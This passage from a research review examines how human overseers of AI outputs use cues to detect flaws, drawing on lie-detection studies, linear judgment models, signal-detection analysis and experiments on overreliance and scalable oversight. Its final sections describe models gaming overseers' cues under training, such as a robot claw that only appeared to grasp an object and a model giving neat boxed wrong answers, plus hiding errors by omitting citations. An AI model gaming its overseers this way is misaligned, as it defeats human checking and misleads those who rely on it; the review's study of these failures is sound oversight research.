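People were also least accurate in the tasks that should best suit a one-cue rule, where each cue deserved more weight than all the weaker cues together. Their accuracy averaged 0.51 in those tasks, compared with 0.66 where all cues deserved equal weight. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people bring simple expectations to a task, and that equal weights fit those expectations. They add that relying on one or a few cues takes some expertise. Presumably the hard part is knowing which cue to pick, and cue-validity feedback would give an overseer that knowledge.

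The results are more encouraging for people who have to find their own cues, as most overseers do. Among tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.62 when judges had to work out the cues and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. Judges who worked out the cues weighted them better (matching of 0.80, against 0.67) but were less consistent (0.75, against 0.83). Only 27 environments were of this kind, and they may have differed from the other 67 in many ways. Still, we can't assume that an overseer who reads a report does worse than one who receives a table of cue scores.

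### Judging nothing but detail

Lie detection has mostly moved towards longer lists of cues. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 52-cue scale that takes three weeks to learn and a $900 million American airport screening programme that uses 92 cues. Training people on such lists has had limited success. Most of the cues are very weak. For the median of 88 behaviours, liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%.

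Verschuere and colleagues proposed using only the best cue. For accounts of past events, they took this to be the amount of detail, because true accounts tend to contain more of it. They tested the idea in nine studies, using spoken and written accounts from students. The students either truthfully described something harmless they had done, such as looking for a place to study, or lied about what they had been doing, in many cases after a staged theft of an exam.

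In the first four studies, one group rated how truthful each statement was, using any cue they liked, and could hardly tell lies from truths. Other groups rated only how detailed a statement was, or how much of it someone could verify, and were told nothing about lying. The second and third studies together had 338 participants. On a scale from −100 to 100, judges who could use any cue gave truthfulness ratings that averaged 27 for true statements and 25 for lies. Ratings of detail averaged 37 for true statements and 15 for lies.

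But a rating of detail still has to be turned into a verdict of true or false. One reviewer objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that the task looked more like labelling statements than detecting deception. The ratings do show that the true statements were more detailed and that untrained people could see this. To get verdicts, the researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each statement and applied the cut-off that had worked best in the other study. This classified 65 to 67% of the statements correctly using detail and 69 to 70% using verifiability, compared with 50 to 52% for free judgments. These results rely on averages across many raters, which are steadier than one person's ratings, whereas an overseer usually works alone.

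In the sixth study, four interviewers gave individual verdicts. They questioned 44 students, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and called it true if they gave it six or more. They were right 79% of the time, but the study had no comparison group. The seventh study tested whether just any single cue would work, and found that ratings of how much the speaker looked away barely separated lies from truths.

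### Fewer cues or a clearer rule

After reviewers asked for a fairer comparison, Verschuere and colleagues ran two more studies in which all participants gave verdicts. One group rated only detail. The other rated detail and three other cues, then combined the four however they chose. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

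| Study | Detail alone, no cut-off | Detail alone, cut-off of six | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, eighth study | 58.93% | – | 54.26% |
| Verschuere and colleagues, ninth study | – | 66.41% | 59.14% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67% | 64.2% |

Both original comparisons were somewhat unfair to the longer list. In the eighth study, participants read that truthful people more often admit to forgetting things, but that cue had no validity in these statements, and another added cue, unexpected complications, had very little. For the ninth study, the researchers replaced the forgetting cue with a better one, but they gave only the one-cue group the cut-off of six.

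The replication helps to separate these effects. With the cut-off, people who used one cue did 2.8 points better than those who used four, but without it they did 1.8 points worse. Zickfeld and Elbæk therefore count the ninth study as replicated but not the eighth, although their Bayesian analysis gave only slight support for a difference even in the ninth. Much of the benefit may come from having a fixed rule for turning a rating into a verdict, and little from ignoring the other cues. The obvious next test is to give people several cues and a rule for combining them, which none of these groups had.

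A fixed rule needs a cut-off, and nobody knows the right one in advance. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report that practitioners often reject detail as a cue for this reason and because they cannot count details during an interview. Rating the detail from 0 to 10 removes the need to count. But the cut-off of six was only an informed guess that split the scale in half, and a cut-off that suits a ten-minute interview may be useless for a two-line answer.

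### When other features colour the cue

An overseer who tries to judge by one cue still sees the rest of the output. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested whether the detail rule still works when people can watch the speaker. In their first study, with 109 participants, it did. People using the rule were right 61% of the time and people judging freely 53%, with no clear difference between video and text.

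For the next two studies, Lob and colleagues picked a set of misleading videos in which honest speakers looked away 80% of the time and liars only 29%, the opposite of what most people expect. In the second study, the rule gave correct verdicts on 83.5% of ordinary videos but only 59.5% of the misleading ones, hardly better than the 56.8% that free judges got right. The rule helped more in the third study, where people using it were right about the misleading videos 68% of the time, compared with 39.4% for free judges. A group that followed a rule based on eye contact was right 19% of the time.

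Participants applied the cut-off to their own ratings in 97% of cases in the second study and 92% in the third, so they did not give up the rule and judge by the speakers' eyes. If the speakers' eyes misled them, it was by making honest speakers seem less detailed. But detail was also a weaker cue in the misleading videos, so some of the drop would probably have occurred wherever the speakers had looked. The original interviewers had rated the honest speakers in that set only two points above the liars for detail, compared with four points in the ordinary set.

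Something similar could happen if an overseer scoring how well a source supports a claim gives higher scores when the answer is well written.

### Why detail may not work for language models

Lob and colleagues say that liars tend to offer less detail because they have to invent particulars that people who lived through an event can remember, and because invented details could expose them if somebody checks. When a reviewer pointed out that professional liars can supply detail anyway, Verschuere and colleagues replied that doing so is risky because every added detail can be checked.

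Neither reason applies well to a language model. A model can produce a page of details as easily as a vague sentence, whether or not they are true, and nothing in how it writes obviously corresponds to a suspect's fear of exposure. The two misleading write-ups in Epoch's test were also detailed. Even human liars can add detail when they have time to rewrite their story. Verschuere and colleagues also limit the cue to memories of events, told by people able and willing to be specific, and few AI outputs resemble that.

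Verifiability may be more useful than detail if someone checks the claims. An overseer could pick two or three specific claims from an agent's report and compare them with the log of its actions. This takes longer than rating how detailed the report is, but a model can't pass the check just by writing more.

### Leaving the combination to a formula

Verschuere and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rated statements on 11 cues before deciding whether each was a lie. They correctly rated the true statements as richer in detail, but their verdicts were no better than chance because they didn't make use of this difference when they combined the cues. An organisation could instead have the overseer score each cue and then combine the scores using a formula with fixed weights.

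Ideally, the weights come from cases where the truth is known. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers for which researchers had fitted such formulas. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.52 with the truth, but this overstates their accuracy because each formula also fitted chance patterns in its own sample. For new statements, Hartwig and Bond estimate a correlation of 0.42, or about 68% correct, whereas people average about 54%. The comparison favours the formulas because they were fitted to many labelled lies and truths told in similar circumstances, and the people had no such help.

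The formulas used from 2 to 255 cues, and the number made no significant difference to how well they worked. The strongest single cue in each sample had an average correlation of 0.43, but picking it after seeing the results inflates its correlation too, so this doesn't show that one cue would do as well as a formula on new cases. Still, a short list seems to lose little accuracy. Verschuere and colleagues cite a similar result from criminal justice, where age and criminal record alone predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm with 137 criteria.

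A team with too few labelled outputs to estimate weights can give every cue the same weight, which Karelaia and Hogarth describe as generally a good default. The team still needs to know that each cue is valid and whether it predicts a better or worse output.

Another option, which psychologists call bootstrapping, is to replace the judge with the lens model's formula for the judge. This needs no ground truth. The formula copies the judge's weights, including the bad ones, but applies them with perfect consistency. If the judge scores the cues accurately, the formula's accuracy is G·Re. The table applies each method to the invented overseer with three cues.

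| Method | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer uses the strongest cue | 0.45 × 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Overseer combines three cues | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Formula copies the overseer's weights | 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Formula gives the cues equal weight | 0.60 × 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Formula uses the best weights | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Equal weights do almost as well as the best ones here, because all three cues are useful and none dominates completely. But a formula cannot make up for careless reading. If the overseer's low consistency comes from missing bad citations, the formula will receive the wrong scores, and all three formula results in the table will be too high.

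### How much the formula gains in practice

On average, a model that copies a judge is more accurate than the judge. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, the models had an accuracy of 0.64 and the judges 0.55. The gap would probably be smaller on new cases, which Karelaia and Hogarth call the only real test.

They also found that copying a judge helps more when the task is predictable and the judge is inconsistent. It helps less when judges find their own cues, when the cues overlap, and when the judges are experts or have had a chance to learn. An experienced programmer who reviews agents' code meets most of the conditions for a small gain.

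*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 35 studies with 52 tasks closer to real decisions, and excludes studies that gave feedback or a chance to learn. The models' average advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks in the models' favour, but the rounded values they list give 35 wins for the models, six ties and 11 losses.

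The results vary widely by task. Models of students who estimated marathon times were more accurate than the students by 0.16 to 0.24. Models of four weather forecasters were no more accurate than the forecasters. In the task nearest to lie detection, six experienced polygraph examiners judged whether people had answered truthfully, and models of the examiners were slightly less accurate than the examiners (−0.06).

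When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar faults, the advantage rose to 0.23. That figure assumes better measurements than any organisation will have, so the uncorrected figures are the better guide for planning. For expert overseers, they suggest a very modest gain from a formula that copies the overseer's own weights. A formula with measured or equal weights might gain more, because it also corrects bad weights, but it requires the team to know which cues are valid.

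### What the formula leaves out

A formula uses only the cues on its list, so it would miss the impossible date in the earlier example. Suppose the overseer who combines three cues also notices such unlisted signs. At C = 0.17, the average for experts, the overseer's accuracy rises from 0.34 to 0.43, which is still below the 0.48 of the formula that copies the overseer. At C = 0.30, the overseer's accuracy rises to 0.51, so switching to that formula would lower accuracy, although a formula with equal weights would still be more accurate than either.

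Most judges seem to lose more through inconsistency than they gain from private knowledge, which is why the copies usually outperform them. An organisation could still use that knowledge by asking overseers to add a score for anything else that looks wrong, and measuring the validity of that score like that of any other cue. The formula would then weight the overseers' hunches according to their measured validity. If overseers could overrule the formula whenever they liked, much of the inconsistency would probably return.

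A formula can also stop fitting without anyone noticing. Suppose a new model's citations nearly all check out, but it makes more errors in arithmetic, which is not on the list. The formula will rate its answers as safer than the old model's. A person who reads the answers might notice the change, and people did do better than the news-trained classifiers on Laubrock's chat messages.

People don't always notice such changes either, and an overseer who strictly applies a one-cue rule can miss them just as a formula can. Whoever remeasures the cue validities should therefore include outputs that passed, because errors that show none of the listed cues will be among them.

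## Better discrimination, more suspicion or misplaced trust

Overseers who learn a list of cues usually change their verdicts, but the new verdicts may be no better than the old ones. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are flawed. Before training, an overseer catches 60% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the sound ones. After training, those rates rise to 75% and 46%. The overseer now catches six more flawed outputs but wrongly flags about ten more sound ones, so the number of correct verdicts falls from 66 to about 62.

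The overseer's sensitivity (d′) has hardly changed. It equals the z-score (position on the normal curve) of the share of flawed outputs caught, minus the z-score of the share of sound outputs flagged. This gives 0.253 − (−0.524) before training and 0.675 − (−0.100) after it, or about 0.78 both times. Only the response threshold has moved, so the overseer now needs less evidence to call an output flawed.

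| Overseer | Flawed outputs caught (of 40) | Sound outputs flagged (of 60) | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 18 | 0.78 | 66 |
| More suspicious | 30 | 28 | 0.78 | 62 |
| More trusting | 18 | 11 | 0.79 | 67 |
| Better at telling them apart | 30 | 18 | 1.20 | 72 |

At a sensitivity of 0.78, this overseer could reach at most about 67 correct verdicts, whatever threshold they used. The more trusting overseer in the table gets that many right but misses 22 flaws instead of 16. An organisation that counts only correct verdicts could therefore reward overseers for letting more flaws through, and one that counts only the flaws caught could reward them for flagging everything.

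### When extra suspicion is worth having

The suspicious overseer catches six more flaws and raises about ten more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed security hole in a payment system easily does that much harm if a false alarm only takes a colleague ten minutes to check.

The trade is much worse when flaws are rare. If only 5% of outputs are flawed, the same shift catches fewer than one extra flaw per hundred outputs and adds about 15 false alarms, so a missed flaw has to be about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the shift. An organisation that wants only more suspicion also doesn't need a training course, because it can tell its overseers to reject whatever they are unsure about.

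Overreliance means accepting an output that should have been rejected, and underreliance means rejecting one that should have been accepted. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that lowering people's trust reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. To avoid overreliance without this side effect, people need to be able to find reasons not to rely on a particular output. Visser and colleagues suggest treating trust and distrust as two separate attitudes, so that someone can use a system willingly and still watch for its failures. They admit that researchers have hardly tested this idea.

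### A short lesson that made students more suspicious

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a lesson that may have shifted only students' threshold for accepting ChatGPT's recommendations. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. All the students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's recommendation on each of eight maths puzzles. Four recommendations were right and four were wrong.

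Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They ignored 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference. Across both kinds of puzzle, they made good decisions about whether to use ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the control group. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.37 for students who had read the longer text and 0.73 for the control group. With so few students, this apparent loss of sensitivity could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

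It seems plausible that the lesson made students averse to ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because averse students should also have accepted fewer wrong recommendations. But acceptance of wrong recommendations did fall by seven points, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a fall of that size from zero.

Thinking longer does not seem to have solved the problem either. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that overreliance comes partly from fast thinking. However, students who took longer over the correct recommendations also rejected more of those (0.35). This pattern looks more like greater suspicion than better discrimination.

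Rejecting a wrong recommendation often didn't help the student solve the puzzle. Students rejected wrong advice 69 times, but chose the right answer from four options in only 22 of those cases, not much better than guessing. Such a rejection is still useful when an overseer can send the doubtful output to somebody else, but it may help very little if the overseer has to correct the output.

The text described ChatGPT's weaknesses in general, so it gave students a reason to doubt every answer but little help in deciding which ones to doubt. Warnings have the same limitation. In the first of three medical experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants learned the AI's error rate as either a level of accuracy or a risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to stop them from following wrong suggestions, although both wordings give the same error rate and neither helps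 people identify which suggestions are wrong. The warning may have made people read more carefully, or it may just have lowered the amount of evidence they needed to reject a suggestion.

Short lessons sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A change in people's threshold for accepting AI outputs could not, alone, have reduced both.

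### A workshop that seems to have improved discrimination

A longer course gave better results in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Two days after the workshop, both groups solved six science problems with a language model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the model needed. The pupils didn't know this. They could use the prompt or write their own, and then had to judge whether the model's answer was correct.

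Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance fell more for poor prompts than for good ones, as one would hope, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the prompt results alone do not rule out a general increase in suspicion.

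The pupils' judgments of the answers are better evidence. Good prompts tended to produce good answers and poor prompts bad ones, and this difference affected the workshop pupils' judgments significantly more than the other group's. The workshop pupils also asked a follow-up question after 59% of the poor prompts they had accepted, compared with 28% in the other group, and their final answers were modestly better.

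Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random, because whole classes attended the workshop according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed for reasons other than the workshop.

If the workshop did work, it may have done better than the Estonian text because its pupils practised. They discussed faults in model answers, predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, and then tried the prompt. This gave them some feedback on their own predictions, on topics other than those in the later test. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about how they monitored their own thinking did not reliably predict how well they handled the model, so an organisation would have to test its overseers on actual outputs.

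### When a missing cue looks like clearance

Training can also make overseers too trusting. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a particular fault appears in 30% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones. Then 12 flawed outputs and three sound ones have the fault, so an output with it has an 80% chance of being flawed, twice the overall rate. Of the 85 outputs without the fault, 28 are flawed, so not finding it lowers the risk only from 40% to 33%.

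An overseer who has learned that the fault "means an 80% chance of an error" can easily assume that an output without it is fairly safe. Looking for the fault and not finding it also feels like having checked the output. Cue-validity feedback should therefore report how often outputs with the cue are flawed and how often outputs without it are, because a single correlation doesn't show that the cue's presence can be more informative than its absence.

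Marks in the text can also reassure people. *HoT (2025)* describes a method that makes a language model highlight the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In one experiment, 63 university students checked whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with or without the highlights. Half of the answers were wrong, and students had at most two minutes per answer.

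| Version of the answer | Correct answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 seconds |
| Not highlighted | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 seconds |

With highlights, students were faster and accepted more correct answers, but they also accepted far more wrong ones. Their averages give a d′ of about 1.14 with highlights and 1.39 without, so the highlights may have made them more trusting and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

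*HoT* argues that the highlights would still help because language models are right much more often than wrong. By these figures, the highlights increase the number of correct verdicts when more than about 75% of answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, students would give about 82 correct verdicts with the highlights and 78 without them. But with the highlights they would miss between four and five of the ten wrong answers instead of about three, and catching wrong answers may be the only reason to have an overseer.

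An AI system's clarifying questions can have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear? (2026)*, participants reviewed responses with planted errors, and in one condition the model asked clarifying questions. In that condition, participants reported 23% of the errors next to a clarifying question and 37% of the others. When the researchers also counted cases in which participants only suspected a problem, the rates were 59% and 68%, and the difference was no longer significant. Participants also accepted paragraphs with errors next to a question more often than paragraphs with other errors. A question about a point may lead people to think that the model has handled that point carefully.

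Both results concern errors in material that the model had marked or asked about. They don't show whether overseers who receive a list of faults overlook faults not on it. To test that, researchers could mark some of the errors in a set of outputs and compare how many of the other errors people catch with and without the marks.

People can learn bad cues from correct advice. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don’t be Fooled (2024)* found that participants learned flawed reasoning from wrong explanations attached to correct AI advice, and that this reasoning still hurt their performance after the AI's help ended. Outcome feedback would not reveal the problem, because the advice was right, and it might even reinforce the flawed reasoning.

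### Confirmation bias in oversight

Overseers who believe that an AI system is usually right may look for evidence that it is right this time too. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can reliably check AI systems more capable than themselves.

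In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first guess, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had obtained the model's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it, which the researchers hoped would counter confirmation bias.

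The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer, although someone who does that shows no sensitivity to whether the answer is right. Participants showed some discrimination, because they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

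Reading arguments for both sides did not improve accuracy overall, but it did make participants more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. This is the improvement an organisation would most want from an overseer. It comes from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer in that conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave, or both. Contradictions were therefore a useful cue, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this cue would not reveal errors that a model makes consistently, or deception by a model that can stay consistent.

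The second experiment gave people much more time and help. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question. These answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. For the wrong answers, experts thought at least one of these points would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth.

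The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so the list gave no measurable benefit. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Research did not protect them from overreliance, and may have made it worse by making them feel they had checked the answer.

This is discouraging for cue lists, but the freelancers' list only covered what to look up and didn't include how strongly any feature predicted an error. Most of its questions also weren't useful. Measured cue validities might have helped the freelancers decide how to use their 20 minutes.

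In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy becomes less useful as fewer questions remain that people can answer and models can't.

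Suspicion also doesn't always lead people to reject false information. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models (2026)*, 77 people worked with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Some hesitated and tried to settle their doubts by asking the same model follow-up questions, then adopted the misinformation anyway.

An early verdict from the AI may start this process. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments on a face-matching task in which people saw an AI's prediction before giving their own verdict. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell steeply and their sensitivity was lower. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide for themselves before seeing the AI's prediction. An overseer could likewise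 score the cues before reading the AI's assessment of its own work.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Explanations have been the usual remedy for bad reliance on AI, with mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 also reported problems such as overreliance or confirmation bias, particularly when the explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

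*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The second case matters most for overseeing highly capable systems. Whether the AI explained its outputs did not account for the differences between studies.

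In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that participants in these studies had too little opportunity to learn, so they recoded all 74. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only ten studies gave any participants outcome feedback, and none of the ten varied it experimentally.

Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. They measured the difference between the team and its better partner in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. A negative g means the team did worse.

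| Condition | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better partner working alone. Teams with both tended to do better than that partner, but the interval includes zero, and the estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

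These are comparisons between studies, not an experiment on feedback. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, AI systems or participants, and any of those could have produced the better results. Berger and colleagues added to their analysis each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That is somewhat reassuring, but ten studies are too few to rule out many other explanations, and the studies may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

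This need not conflict with the laboratory studies in which outcome feedback taught people little. People who receive AI advice can learn something simpler than the weights of several cues, such as whether the AI tends to be right when its explanation looks good. Without seeing outcomes, they cannot find out that a convincing explanation is a poor cue, and may trust it too much. Feedback could therefore teach people how well explanations predict whether the AI is right, although an organisation could also measure this and tell them directly.

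Berger and colleagues found some support for this idea in three studies with data on individual trials. Participants learned over time to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals. Most of the pooled studies reported only whole-session averages, which would hide this learning.

People can become more accurate with an AI's help without learning to recognise false information themselves, so working with an AI for longer isn't enough in itself. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)*, participants judged information more accurately while talking with a chatbot that corrected their mistakes, but their accuracy on items they judged alone after these conversations fell steadily over four weeks. The researchers suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness may explain part of the fall.

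### Telling people where an AI is weak

Overseers need to know which outputs to suspect, and an overall error rate doesn't identify them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* suggests simple reports on how a model can be expected to behave, because an everyday user may not know how to interpret a benchmark score of 85%. Such a report would be even more useful if it listed the tasks on which the model fails.

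The closest positive evidence comes from experiments that give people this kind of information. Rieger and colleagues (2025), whom Berger and colleagues cite, report that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a dynamic control task, where the situation keeps changing as people work. But performance in such a task depends on more than how people rely on the AI, and the task is very different from reviewing a finished report.

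In a similar study, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automatically searched for types of case on which an AI often failed, described them in words and taught them to people. After this training, people classified images more accurately with an AI's help but did no better at answering exam questions with a language model's help.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the second attempt failed. The language model did have weak areas worth teaching, but Mozannar's method did not accurately find the known ones. Participants may therefore have learned poor cues, in which case their results are weak evidence of how well people use good ones.

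Whether teaching helped also depended on the measure. In their own user study, Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions but did not make people and the model more accurate when working together. Someone can correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it, just as the Estonian students often rejected a wrong recommendation and then picked another wrong answer. The predictions are the more relevant measure for an overseer who only has to decide which outputs need an expert's attention.

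This is probably the best evidence so far that information about an AI's failures can improve discrimination. But the cue was the type of question, which people can see before the model answers, so it cannot help them tell right answers from wrong ones to questions of the same type.

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a weakness is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that the weakness accounts for. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones on questions of that type, so a ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong. On a set of school maths problems, the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five types of question with a ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had only one such type, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

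One weakness is easier to remember than five, but an overseer who knew GPT-4o's weak spot and relaxed on all other questions would be less careful where the model made almost 89% of its errors. Overseers therefore need to know what share of the model's errors a weakness accounts for, as well as its error rate. Otherwise, a correct warning about one type of question could lead them to trust the model too much on the rest.

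## What happens when AI systems adapt to the cues

Cue validities can shift because a new model writes differently or because overseers use the cues. If overseers reject outputs that show a cue, outputs without it may become more common.

AI systems can adapt to the cues in two ways. Developers may train a model on overseers' verdicts, which makes whatever the overseers penalise rarer, whether or not the outputs improve. The list of cues may also become public, and then people can use it to disguise AI-written text, and later models can learn it. Either can lead to gaming, where a cue changes in a way that makes an output look better without making it better.

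Training on overseers' verdicts can cause gaming even if the model doesn't intend it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If overseers mark down answers with bad citations, the model will produce fewer bad citations, but it may do this either by making better-supported claims or by making the same errors and leaving out the citations that would reveal them. Both kinds of answer get the same score, so training reinforces them equally.

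*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp an object by repeatedly showing a person two video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The person saw the scene from only one angle. Without any intent to deceive, the system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Models can also find it much easier to learn what a good answer looks like than to learn how to solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earns some reward for a correct answer and some for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are too hard for it, the model quickly learns to produce neat, confident, boxed answers that are still wrong.

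### How a good cue can become harmful

Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a cue appears in 60% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones. An overseer who flags every output with the cue catches 24 flawed outputs and accepts 48 sound ones, so 72 verdicts are correct, compared with 60 if the overseer accepted everything.

Now suppose the model adapts until the cue appears in only 15% of flawed outputs, while the number of flawed outputs stays the same. The same rule catches six flawed outputs and still raises 12 false alarms, so only 54 verdicts are correct. Outputs with the cue are now less likely to be flawed than those without it (a third compared with 41%), and the cue's validity has fallen from 0.41 to −0.06.

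Once the cue appears in fewer than 30% of flawed outputs, the overseer would get more verdicts right by accepting everything than by following the rule, even though the cue remains evidence of a flaw until that share falls below 20%. Below the 30% threshold, an overseer who learned the cue well and applies it consistently will do worse than one who never learned it.

The number of flagged outputs has fallen from 36 to 18, which looks like progress to the overseer because an improved model should also produce fewer flagged outputs.

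### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual version is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can change a case's features before Jury judges it, but each change takes resources. Jury wants its verdicts to match what the case deserved before the change, and Contestant wants to be accepted without using too many resources.

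Their example is a school that selects pupils. The number of books in a home is strongly correlated with success at school, but once parents know that the school uses this number as a cue, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Jury can sometimes allow for this in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book costs £10 and a place at the school is worth £500 to a family. A family will then buy up to about 50 books to get in. If the school wants pupils from homes that had at least 100 books to begin with, it can require 150. Families with 100 books will find it just worth buying the other 50, and families with fewer won't find it worth the money.

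This works only because books cost money. A language model can make an answer longer or more confident with almost no effort, so there is no threshold of length or confidence that only good answers would reach. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where changing some cues would hurt the spammer. For example, a spammer who removes the link to malicious software from a message defeats the purpose of sending it. Their method classified spam more accurately than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

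Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. Secrecy offers even less protection when developers train a model on the verdicts, because the verdicts already reflect the cue list and the model never needs to see it.

### When optimising for a cue improves the output

The main reply is that some cues are worth optimising for. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the standard theory assumes changing the features does not change the true outcome. This assumption holds for unread books, but not for a pupil who responds to an entrance test by learning the material.

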